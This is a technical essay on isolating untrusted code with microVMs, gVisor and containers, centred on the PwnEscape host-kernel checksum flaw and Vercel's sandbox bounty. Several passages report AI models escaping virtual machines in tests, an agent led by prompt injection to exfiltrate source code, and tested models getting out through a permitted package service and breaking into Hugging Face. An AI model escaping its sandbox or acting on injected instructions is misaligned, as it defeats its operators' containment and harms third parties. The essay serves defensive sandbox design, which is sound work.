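The best-known flaw in an emulated device is VENOM (CVE-2015-3456), which Jason Geffner of the security firm CrowdStrike disclosed in May 2015. It was in QEMU's emulated floppy disk controller, in code dating from 2004. A guest could send the controller more data than its buffer could hold and so overwrite other memory in the QEMU process. Hardly anyone still used floppy disks by 2015, but many virtualization products gave each new virtual machine a floppy drive by default. On some systems, a separate bug kept the controller active even after an administrator had removed the drive.

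Firecracker has no floppy controller, so it could not have had this flaw. Virtual machines were still vulnerable after administrators removed the floppy drive, so leaving a device out of the program is safer than switching it off.

A small VMM can still have flaws in the devices it keeps, such as the 2026 memory error in Firecracker's virtio code. Adding features that users want also brings back some of the attack surface that the VMM's designers avoided.

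### KVM

An attacker who takes over the kernel through a KVM flaw bypasses any restrictions on the VMM. Replacing QEMU with Firecracker doesn't remove the flaw, because both rely on KVM.

A VMM can reduce the exposure a little by hiding optional processor features from its guests. The most important is nested virtualization, which takes a lot of intricate code because KVM must imitate the processor's virtualization features for the guest, including a further layer of address translation. CVE-2026-99312 concerns nested virtualization on AMD processors. An operator can switch the feature off if its tenants run only ordinary programs, but a cloud provider has to leave it on if customers want to run Firecracker on rented virtual machines.

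Old flaws can survive in virtualization code, as they do elsewhere in the kernel. Linux Magazine describes a 16-year-old flaw that let an attacker escape from a virtual machine and run code on the host. People also easily confuse KVM with the rest of the kernel. In the same magazine, Wallen's *PwnEscape Poses VM Vulnerability* (2026) calls PwnEscape a KVM flaw, although the flaw is in networking code.

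AI models can now find and combine flaws of these kinds. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* counts three escapes by an AI model from a QEMU/KVM machine, though the first attempt only froze the host. The model also froze a Firecracker host, using kernel flaws that Linux's developers had already fixed, but it did not escape. This fits the view that having fewer devices helps, although it was one test with a limited running time.

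### Vercel's bounty

PwnEscape became known through a bounty offered by Vercel, a cloud company that hosts web applications. Its Vercel Sandbox service runs untrusted code, including code that AI agents write. The service runs on physical servers rented from Amazon, and each sandbox gets its own Firecracker microVM, which has its own guest kernel and runs the customer's code in a Linux container (Vercel, 2026).

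Vercel treats the microVM as the security boundary and the container as a convenience for developers. It assumes that a hostile customer already has root in the container and full control of the guest kernel. The bounty would therefore have paid nothing to a researcher who escaped from the container but reached only the guest kernel, so a flaw like Copy Fail would not have qualified unless it also affected the host.

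Vercel also enforces network rules on the host, where code in the microVM can't switch them off. The bounty covered attempts to get around these rules without leaving the microVM. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports a flaw of this type, separate from PwnEscape.

The programme ran for two weeks from 18 August 2026. Vercel offered between $1,000 and $50,000 per report, up to a total of $1 million. It reserved the highest reward for flaws that let an attacker read or change another customer's data. Researchers had to demonstrate each attack on a running sandbox, so a flaw found only by reading code did not qualify. The results are therefore better evidence of real weaknesses than a count of CVEs.

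Before opening the programme, Vercel used an AI model without safeguards to attack its own sandbox. The model studied the guest kernel, built a virtual machine to test its ideas and wrote a fuzzer, but didn't escape.

Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai then found PwnEscape. He told The Hacker News that an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the reasoning, while the researchers directed the work and tested its findings on their own machines (*Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory*, 2026). According to Wallen, Yibelo won $50,000, the most Vercel offered for a single report.

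The first public description of the flaw wrongly placed it in KVM. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reports that Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, announced it on 3 October as a KVM zero-day (a flaw that has no fix when it is discovered). Details published on 15 October corrected the error. The correction matters to operators because they can fix or avoid a flaw in KVM by changing how a host runs virtual machines, whereas this one was in code that a Linux host also uses for its own network traffic.

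### The flaw in the host's network code

PwnEscape originated in an optimisation for computing network checksums. A checksum is a number computed from a packet's contents so that the receiver can detect damage. Computing it takes processor time, and many physical network cards do it for the kernel. Virtual network cards do the same for guests. The guest leaves the checksum unfinished and attaches metadata that specifies where in the packet the host should do the calculation and where it should write the result.

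*PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026), an advisory from the Linux distribution AlmaLinux, explains that the host kernel never compared this metadata with the packet's IPv4 header, which sits at the front and holds the addresses and lengths. A hostile guest could supply metadata that made the host write the checksum over part of the header after the kernel had already read it and accepted it as valid. In Yibelo's example, the change made the kernel treat a 20-byte header as 60 bytes long.

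OpenNET's *PwnEscape* (2026) classifies this as a time-of-check to time-of-use error, in which data changes after a program checks it but before the program uses it. The PwnEscape attacker didn't need good timing, because the kernel itself changed the header.

The hardware barrier around the guest's memory kept working during the attack, but it doesn't control what the host kernel reads on the guest's behalf. Given the wrong header length, the kernel read past the end of the packet and sent the extra bytes as if they were the guest's data.

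Firecracker's jail could not help either, because the flawed code ran in the host kernel. The jail's filter can't inspect packets, and it has to allow the system call that passes them to the host because the guest would have no network without it.

Firecracker's own code handles each packet before the host kernel does, so it could in principle have rejected bad checksum metadata and protected the host despite the kernel's flaw. Yibelo's success on Firecracker machines shows that it did not. To add such a check, Firecracker's developers would have had to anticipate that the kernel did not check the metadata itself.

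Disk requests expose less of the kernel than packets do. When a guest writes to its virtual disk, the host stores the contents without interpreting them, but the host's network code has to read a packet's headers to decide where to send it. Every field the kernel interprets is a place where a bug like PwnEscape can occur. An attacker inside a microVM without a network card could not have used this route to the host, but few customers could use such a microVM.

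### What leaked in production and what happened in the laboratory

Yibelo demonstrated three effects of the flaw, but only one of them on Vercel's production system:

| Effect | Where Yibelo showed it |
|---|---|
| Reading the host's memory | Vercel's production sandboxes |
| Crashing the host | Yibelo's own machines |
| Running code as root on the host | Yibelo's own machines |

Each packet could return about 32 bytes of the host's memory, according to Vercel's findings, which The Hacker News reports. An attacker could repeat this for as long as the guest kept sending packets. At 10,000 packets a second, for example, the total would be

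10,000 × 32 bytes = 320,000 bytes per second,

or about 1.15 GB an hour. This overstates the damage, since the bytes come from whatever the kernel has stored just past the packet, and many would be repeated or meaningless. But 32 bytes is also the length of a 256-bit encryption key, so even one packet could in theory carry a valuable secret.

Vercel said that no report in the programme showed anyone reading a customer's files, secrets or application data. That doesn't rule out that such data could have leaked. If Wallen's figure for the reward is right, Vercel paid the amount it had reserved for flaws that expose other customers' data, which suggests it took that possibility seriously.

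In the laboratory, two packets crashed a host and every sandbox on it. A crash is less serious than data theft, but it affects more customers when more of them share a machine. One hostile guest could have stopped all the others on Amazon's example server, which has room for about 3,000 small functions.

Yibelo also used the flaw to write to the host kernel's memory and run a program as root on test machines that matched Vercel's set-up. Yibelo said this was not a claim of root access to any company's production systems. The leak nevertheless proves that Vercel's production hosts ran the flawed code and that a guest could reach it. An attacker could therefore probably have done more there, although small differences in hardware or kernel settings can defeat an exploit that works in a laboratory.

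pwn.ai said that it found no misconfiguration in Vercel's sandbox and that Vercel had hardened it beyond the industry's usual standard. This distinguishes PwnEscape from the many container escapes that depend on careless settings. In mid-October, The Hacker News knew of no real attacks that used the flaw.

### A partial fix for an 18-year-old flaw

AlmaLinux traces the flaw to two kernel additions. In 2008, developers let the virtual network interfaces that VMMs use accept checksum metadata, and in 2010 they did the same for packet sockets. Privileged programs use these sockets to send packets they have built themselves. The flaw therefore existed for about 18 years, starting a decade before AWS released Firecracker, and every kernel AlmaLinux had ever shipped contained it.

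The kernel's developers gave PwnEscape a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The same record lists the attack as local, meaning that the attacker must already be running code in a guest, but anyone with an account on a public cloud can do that. The scoring formula gives a higher score to flaws whose effects cross from one protected system into another. Without that increase, PwnEscape would score 8.4, below the threshold of 9.0 for a Critical rating.

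Michael Tsirkin of Red Hat wrote the fix. Before completing a checksum, the kernel now checks in five places that the checksum metadata doesn't point into the IPv4 header. But packets with bad metadata can still enter the kernel's network code. In their description, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-99999* (2026), the developers say the kernel shouldn't let such packets in and call the new check a "defence in depth measure". A fuller check at the point of entry needed more work.

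The fix should stop the known attack, but any other code that relies on the same metadata without checking it would remain vulnerable until the fuller check is ready. The Dirty Frag fix had already left a related flaw open in this way.

Distributions again needed time to deliver the fix. On 16 October, a day after the details became public, AlmaLinux had patched kernels for versions 8, 9 and 10 in its testing repository but none in production. It asked users to help test the kernels and said operators of clouds and code sandboxes were most at risk.

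Only the host's operator can install this fix. A tenant could protect its own virtual machine from Copy Fail by updating the guest kernel, but updating the guest gave no protection against PwnEscape, because the attack came from a neighbour and passed through the host.

The operator of a service that runs short functions can stop sending new work to a host, wait a few minutes for it to empty, and then restart it to install the fix. Hosts with sandboxes that run for days are harder to update because the operator has to stop the sandboxes or move them to another host. Long-lived microVMs may therefore spend more time on a vulnerable host, even when their operator receives the fix on the same day as other operators.

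### The Firecracker breakout

On 8 November, OpenNET reported that pwn.ai had shown how to use PwnEscape to break out of a Firecracker virtual machine and run code as root on the host. According to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*, the result undercuts sandboxes that rely on defence in depth.

The breakout used an already known flaw. In October, AlmaLinux reported that Yibelo had gained root on KVM and Firecracker machines and was holding back the details for a later article. The November publication appears to be that article. It raised the risk mainly for operators who had not yet installed the fix, because attackers could now learn from a method that pwn.ai had kept private for more than three weeks. A host with the October fix should be safe from this method.

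With PwnEscape, an attacker who controlled the guest could go straight to the host kernel, as with a KVM flaw. This contradicts a common description of Firecracker's defences, in which an attacker has to defeat the virtual machine and then the jail. That description is true of a flaw in Firecracker's devices.

The demonstration by pwn.ai does not establish whether AWS Lambda was open to the same attack. It took place on other machines, and AWS runs Firecracker on its own servers with its own kernels and network set-up. Whether a guest on Lambda could have delivered bad checksum metadata to the host depends on details of that set-up that the demonstration does not reveal.

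### Whether gVisor was affected

It is not known whether PwnEscape affected gVisor. OpenNET notes that attackers could adapt the exploit to other hypervisors and isolation mechanisms that use Linux's standard network code, and its headline mentions containers as well as hypervisors. gVisor uses that code too, because the host forwards the packets its sandboxes send.

gVisor's design gives some reason to expect that the flaw was harder to reach. A Firecracker guest runs its own kernel, so an attacker with root in the guest can write any checksum metadata. In gVisor the Sentry normally builds the packets, so the attacker would probably have to take over the Sentry first or find a request that makes it produce bad metadata by mistake.

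This argument is based on gVisor's design, and only a test could confirm it. If it is right, gVisor would have had an advantage over Firecracker against this flaw, even though Firecracker usually exposes less of the host.

### What microVMs still share

PwnEscape shows that microVMs do not end shared-kernel risk. Each workload has its own kernel, but all the guests on a machine still share the host's kernel, and a single mistake in it exposed them all to any hostile guest. Vercel points out that nearly every large cloud separates its customers with this same layer of Linux, so the danger was not limited to Vercel's service.

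Switching to another microVM product would have made little difference. *AI Code Sandboxes* found clear architectural differences between microVMs, user-space kernels and containers, but not between products of the same kind. PwnEscape fits this pattern, since QEMU and Firecracker guests can both send packets through the host's network code.

MicroVMs still put most kernel flaws out of a tenant's reach. Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and GhostLock all started with system calls from an ordinary program, and in a microVM those calls go to the guest kernel. A kernel flaw can threaten the host only if it is in the much smaller part of the host kernel that a guest can influence.

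How much an operator gains from this also depends on how many tenants share each host. Suppose that 20 published flaws a year allow an escape from a container and only 2 allow an escape from a microVM, and that a host stays exposed for five days after each. A container host is then open to a published exploit for 100 days a year and a microVM host for 10. If one tenant in 1,000 is hostile and each host has 100 tenants, about 9.5% of hosts have a hostile tenant. The average time that a host has both a hostile tenant and a published way out is

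100 days × 9.5% = 9.5 days a year for containers, and

10 days × 9.5% = 0.95 days a year for microVMs.

But an operator who trusts microVMs may put many more tenants on each machine. With 3,000 tenants, the share of hosts with at least one hostile tenant rises to 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%, and the average becomes

10 days × 95% = 9.5 days a year.

In this example, the denser microVM hosts are at risk for as long as the container hosts were, and each escape exposes 30 times as many tenants. The numbers are invented, but the effect is real, and Firecracker's low memory use makes such density possible. An operator who moves from containers to microVMs has fewer host flaws to fix but still has to fix each one as quickly as before.

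## Choosing isolation for untrusted workloads

AWS, Google and Microsoft all sell services for running untrusted code, and all three put a second kernel between that code and the host. They chose different designs, partly because their customers need different things.

### What operators chose

AWS uses Firecracker for Lambda and for Fargate, a service that runs customers' containers. Each Lambda environment has its own microVM. AWS states that no two environments share a kernel, which is true of the guest kernels, but environments on the same server still depend on one host kernel. On Fargate, each task (one or more containers run together) gets a new instance that AWS uses only once and for only one customer.

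When AWS launched Lambda MicroVMs in 2026, it said customers needed another option because conventional virtual machines take minutes to start, containers need a lot of custom hardening before they can safely run untrusted code, and ordinary Lambda functions don't suit long interactive sessions. The service gives each user or session a microVM that can run for up to eight hours in total.

By 2020, Google Cloud had built gVisor into App Engine, Cloud Run and Cloud Functions, which run customers' code without requiring them to manage servers. Cloud Run now offers microVMs too. Google Cloud's *Security design overview* recommends gVisor for its small, closely reviewed codebase and microVMs for compatibility and speed. Both options combine a software kernel with a hardware-backed layer comparable to a virtual machine, so Cloud Run customers who use gVisor don't rely on the Sentry alone.

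Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), a managed Kubernetes service, lets customers choose a sandbox for each pod. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* describes two options, gVisor and a microVM that uses Kata Containers with Cloud Hypervisor. According to Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox*, the microVM isolates more strongly than gVisor because each pod has a dedicated virtual machine. This judgement deserves some weight because Google developed gVisor.

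Services for AI agents are just as divided. InfoQ (2026) compared the products of the large cloud providers, and Ray, a system for spreading computation over many machines, has an experimental sandbox of its own:

| Service | Isolation |
|---|---|
| AWS Lambda MicroVMs | Firecracker |
| Vercel Sandbox | A container inside a Firecracker microVM |
| Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions | MicroVMs on Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor |
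| GKE Agent Sandbox | gVisor |
| Ray Sandboxes | gVisor |

OpenAI appears to use both gVisor and microVMs. When the blogger pncnmnp asked ChatGPT to print the kernel log of the container in which it runs code, the log began with gVisor's start-up message. According to The Stack, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj argued in a conference talk that microVMs are clearly better than containers or gVisor for agents' code. OpenAI now requires sandboxes based on virtual machines for its high-risk or untrusted model code.

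These choices are only weak evidence about which design is safer. Amazon and Google each developed one of the two and have engineers who know it well, so each would have reason to choose its own design even if the other were slightly more secure.

### Five questions

An operator can decide how much isolation a workload needs by considering who wrote the code, what else is on the host and how much damage the code could do. The designs that can provide that isolation depend on which system calls and devices the workload uses and whether the host supports virtualization.

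1. Who wrote the code? Code from a company's own developers is unlikely to attack the host, although an intruder may take it over. Operators should treat code from customers, strangers or an AI model as hostile, whatever its author intended. In a transcript published by AI Engineer, Bhardwaj says that a model might try to get root simply because it is overzealous in helping.
2. What else is on the host? When several containers share an ordinary rented machine, AWS warns that one may be able to read another task's credentials and temporary files, including those that finished tasks left behind. GKE requires customers to keep some machines free of sandboxes so that system services run apart from untrusted code.
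3. What would a compromise expose? This includes data inside the sandbox. If the most valuable data is there, a stronger kernel boundary adds little, and the operator should first try to move the data out.
4. Which system calls and devices does the workload need? On GKE, a program that needs a GPU or TPU has to use gVisor, because the microVMs support neither. Programs that need the full Linux kernel, or that make many small system calls, are better off in a microVM.
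5. Does the machine support virtualization? If not, the operator can use gVisor or rent ready-made microVMs.

Sometimes neither design fits well, as with an untrusted GPU program that needs strong isolation. gVisor doesn't protect against every flaw in Nvidia's driver, and Google advises against time-sharing a GPU between sandboxed pods because the GPU doesn't fully isolate them. Giving each tenant a separate machine is safer in this case.

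### Three cases

The same questions lead to different choices for a company's own web service, a server that grades students' programs and an AI agent that installs software:

| | Web service | Student grader | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the code | The company and its software suppliers | Hundreds of students | An AI model and the publishers of packages |
| Also on the host | The company's other services | Other students' work | Other users' sessions |
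| Likely target | Customer database | Hidden tests and grades | The user's files and access keys |
| What the code needs | Known system calls | Common language runtimes, no network | Unpredictable system calls, root and some network access |
| Suitable sandbox | Hardened container | gVisor | MicroVM |

A hardened container is usually enough for the web service. The company knows which system calls the service makes, so it can write a tight filter and run the program without administrator privilege. An intruder is more likely to exploit a bug in the web application to read the customer database, and neither gVisor nor a microVM would stop that. A database account that can read only the necessary tables would limit the loss.

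Some parts of the service may need more protection. Google lists processing external media as a use for its sandboxes, and an image converter is a typical example because it decodes files from strangers. The company could run the converter alone in gVisor, without access to the network or the database. Google also suggests sandboxes for high-value containers that share a machine with other workloads, so the payment system might need one too.

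The student grader has to assume that at least one submission is hostile. Suppose that 300 students each submit a Python program. gVisor runs Python well and works on a server without virtualization support. If each sandbox takes 0.2 seconds to start, the upper limit Google gives for GKE, the whole class adds

300 × 0.2 s = 60 s

of start-up time. Each submission should get a new sandbox with no network access and with limits on memory, processes and running time. These limits will probably be needed more often than the second kernel, since students write endless loops far more often than kernel exploits.

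The sandbox doesn't protect anything that the grader puts inside it. If the expected answers are there, a student's program can read them and print them as its own results. The grader should therefore pass in only the test inputs and compare the outputs outside the sandbox. The grades should be stored on another machine, so that a program can't reach them even if it escapes. For an operating-systems course in which students load their own kernel modules, the grader would need microVMs. In GKE's microVMs, a privileged container gets root only in the guest.

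The AI agent needs the most freedom. The packages it installs can run setup scripts, often as root, and nobody can predict which system calls their programs will make. A microVM is therefore the best fit if the machine supports one. gVisor is a reasonable substitute, since Tencent found that most common development tools work in it. Either way, each task or user session should have its own sandbox.

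Installing packages usually requires a network connection, but running the finished program often doesn't. Vercel suggests opening the network for installation and closing it before untrusted code runs. Its example copies in the input data while the network is still open, which is risky if the data is private, because a malicious package could leave a process running that sends the data elsewhere. It would be safer to install the packages, restrict the network to the data's source, copy in the data and then close the network completely.

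Google Cloud's *Code execution in Cloud Run* describes sandboxes that an agent can create inside its own Cloud Run container. By default, these sandboxes block all outgoing traffic and don't inherit the container's environment variables, where programs often keep keys. But the code in them can read the container's files by default, so developers shouldn't keep keys in those files either.

### Which failure each layer covers

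Operators can add other measures to gVisor or a microVM, and each covers a different failure:

| Layer | Failure it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A container inside a microVM | One program interferes with the same tenant's other programs | A hostile program with a guest kernel exploit can take over the guest |
| One tenant per host | An escape or hardware leak exposes other tenants | The tenant's own data and services elsewhere on the network |
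| Fast host patching | Attackers use a known flaw in the host | Flaws that nobody has reported or fixed |
| Disposable sandboxes | Malware or private data remains for the next job | Data that has already left the sandbox |

Cloud Run separates the containers within an instance, but Google describes that boundary as weaker than the one around the instance. Like Vercel, Google doesn't rely on the inner container to keep customers apart.

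Giving each tenant a whole physical server protects against the widest range of host flaws, but it is expensive. Fargate's single-tenant instances don't necessarily provide this isolation, because an instance can be a virtual machine on a server that AWS also uses for other customers. For gVisor pods, GKE defends against hardware leaks more cheaply with core scheduling, a Linux feature that stops different sandboxes from sharing a processor core at the same time.

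Time limits on sandboxes make patching easier, since a server full of Lambda MicroVMs would empty within eight hours if AWS stopped sending it new ones. AWS also lists host patching for Fargate as its own responsibility, but customers still have to update the software in their containers.

Disposable sandboxes help only if the operator discards their contents. Cloud Run deletes an instance's state when the instance ends, but its sandboxes for agents can save files to an archive and load them into the next sandbox. If malicious code changes those files, the next sandbox will load the changed versions. Operators should save only the files that a later job needs and treat them as untrusted.

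Layers of isolation offer less protection if they depend on the same host kernel. For example, a container might run inside a Firecracker microVM, with the jailer around Firecracker and a firewall on the host. The container depends on the guest kernel, but the microVM, the jail and the firewall all depend on the host kernel. A flaw like PwnEscape, which was in the host's network code, could let an attacker bypass all three. Adding another seccomp filter or namespace on the same host would not change this.

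An isolation layer is more independent if it keeps working after an attacker takes over the host. Putting tenants on separate servers meets this test, as does running network controls on other equipment. OpenAI now uses two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk model code, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster. Its new design assumes that an attacker may compromise any single workload, service or machine.

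### What no kernel boundary covers

Even a sandbox without flaws lets code do whatever the operator has permitted. If an agent can read a company's source code and connect to any website, it can upload the source code. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) describes how this could happen through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI model reads, such as a bug report, log entry or package. The agent then sends the data over an ordinary network connection, without exploiting a flaw in gVisor, Firecracker or the kernel.

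Sandboxed code can also escape through services it is allowed to use. Google warns that an attacker may exploit flaws in databases, other containers or storage drivers that sandboxed code can reach. Storage drivers are especially risky because they run outside the sandbox and may have privileged access to the host. OpenAI (2026) reported that in July 2026, AI models it was testing without direct internet access got out through a package service they were allowed to use and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

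A stronger kernel boundary can come with weaker network defaults. Cloud machines can usually reach a metadata service, which provides details about the machine and sometimes credentials. On GKE, gVisor pods can't reach the machine's metadata by default, but microVM pods can unless the operator adds a network rule. An operator who switched from gVisor to microVMs for better isolation could expose this information by accident.

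### Network rules and credentials outside the sandbox

Untrusted code may gain root inside its sandbox and then switch off a firewall or read a key stored there, so Tuttle argues for keeping both outside the sandbox. Vercel's firewall runs on the host and checks outgoing TCP connections and name lookups.

If a program finds the key to an online service in a sandbox file, it can send the key to an outsider, who may still be using it long after the operator deletes the sandbox. Vercel can instead add the key to a request after it leaves the microVM, and only if the request is going to a destination the customer has chosen. Deno, which also sells sandboxes, does the same. Customers can restrict a key further, for example so that an agent can submit results to a service but can't read other data from it.

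This stops code from copying the key but not from misusing it. If an agent has permission to delete records, hidden instructions could make it delete the wrong ones, and the firewall would treat the request as valid. The key should therefore have only the permissions the task needs.

Data can also leak through an approved destination. A website that lets an agent download code may also accept uploads, including to an attacker's account. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* explains that the company's firewall normally checks only the host name at the start of an encrypted connection, so it can't tell an upload from a download. For chosen domains, it can decrypt requests and reject those the customer hasn't allowed. But the firewall then has access to everything in those requests, and a flaw in it could expose that data.

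Some default settings are looser than a customer might expect. Vercel's sandboxes can connect to the whole internet until the customer sets a policy. A rule that adds a key to certain requests still lets other requests to the same domain through without the key. At E2B, allowing a single domain also leaves a public DNS server reachable unless the customer changes another setting. Customers should test their rules by trying to reach blocked destinations from inside the sandbox.

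The firewall can also have flaws. On 12 October 2026, the security startup AIR reported one in Vercel's network filter that let code send data to destinations that weren't on the approved list. According to Smalley, AIR said Vercel needed time to fix it. AIR had found no sign that attackers had used the flaw but couldn't rule it out. A stronger virtual machine would not help against this flaw, because the data leaves through the network.

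Rules and keys outside the microVM may still be on the same host. Vercel's firewall adds keys there, so an attacker who escapes to the host might be able to steal them or change the rules. Customers can reduce this risk by having the firewall forward requests to a proxy on another machine. The proxy holds the key and decides which requests to allow. An attacker who controls the host might still be able to send requests through the proxy, but couldn't copy the key from the host.
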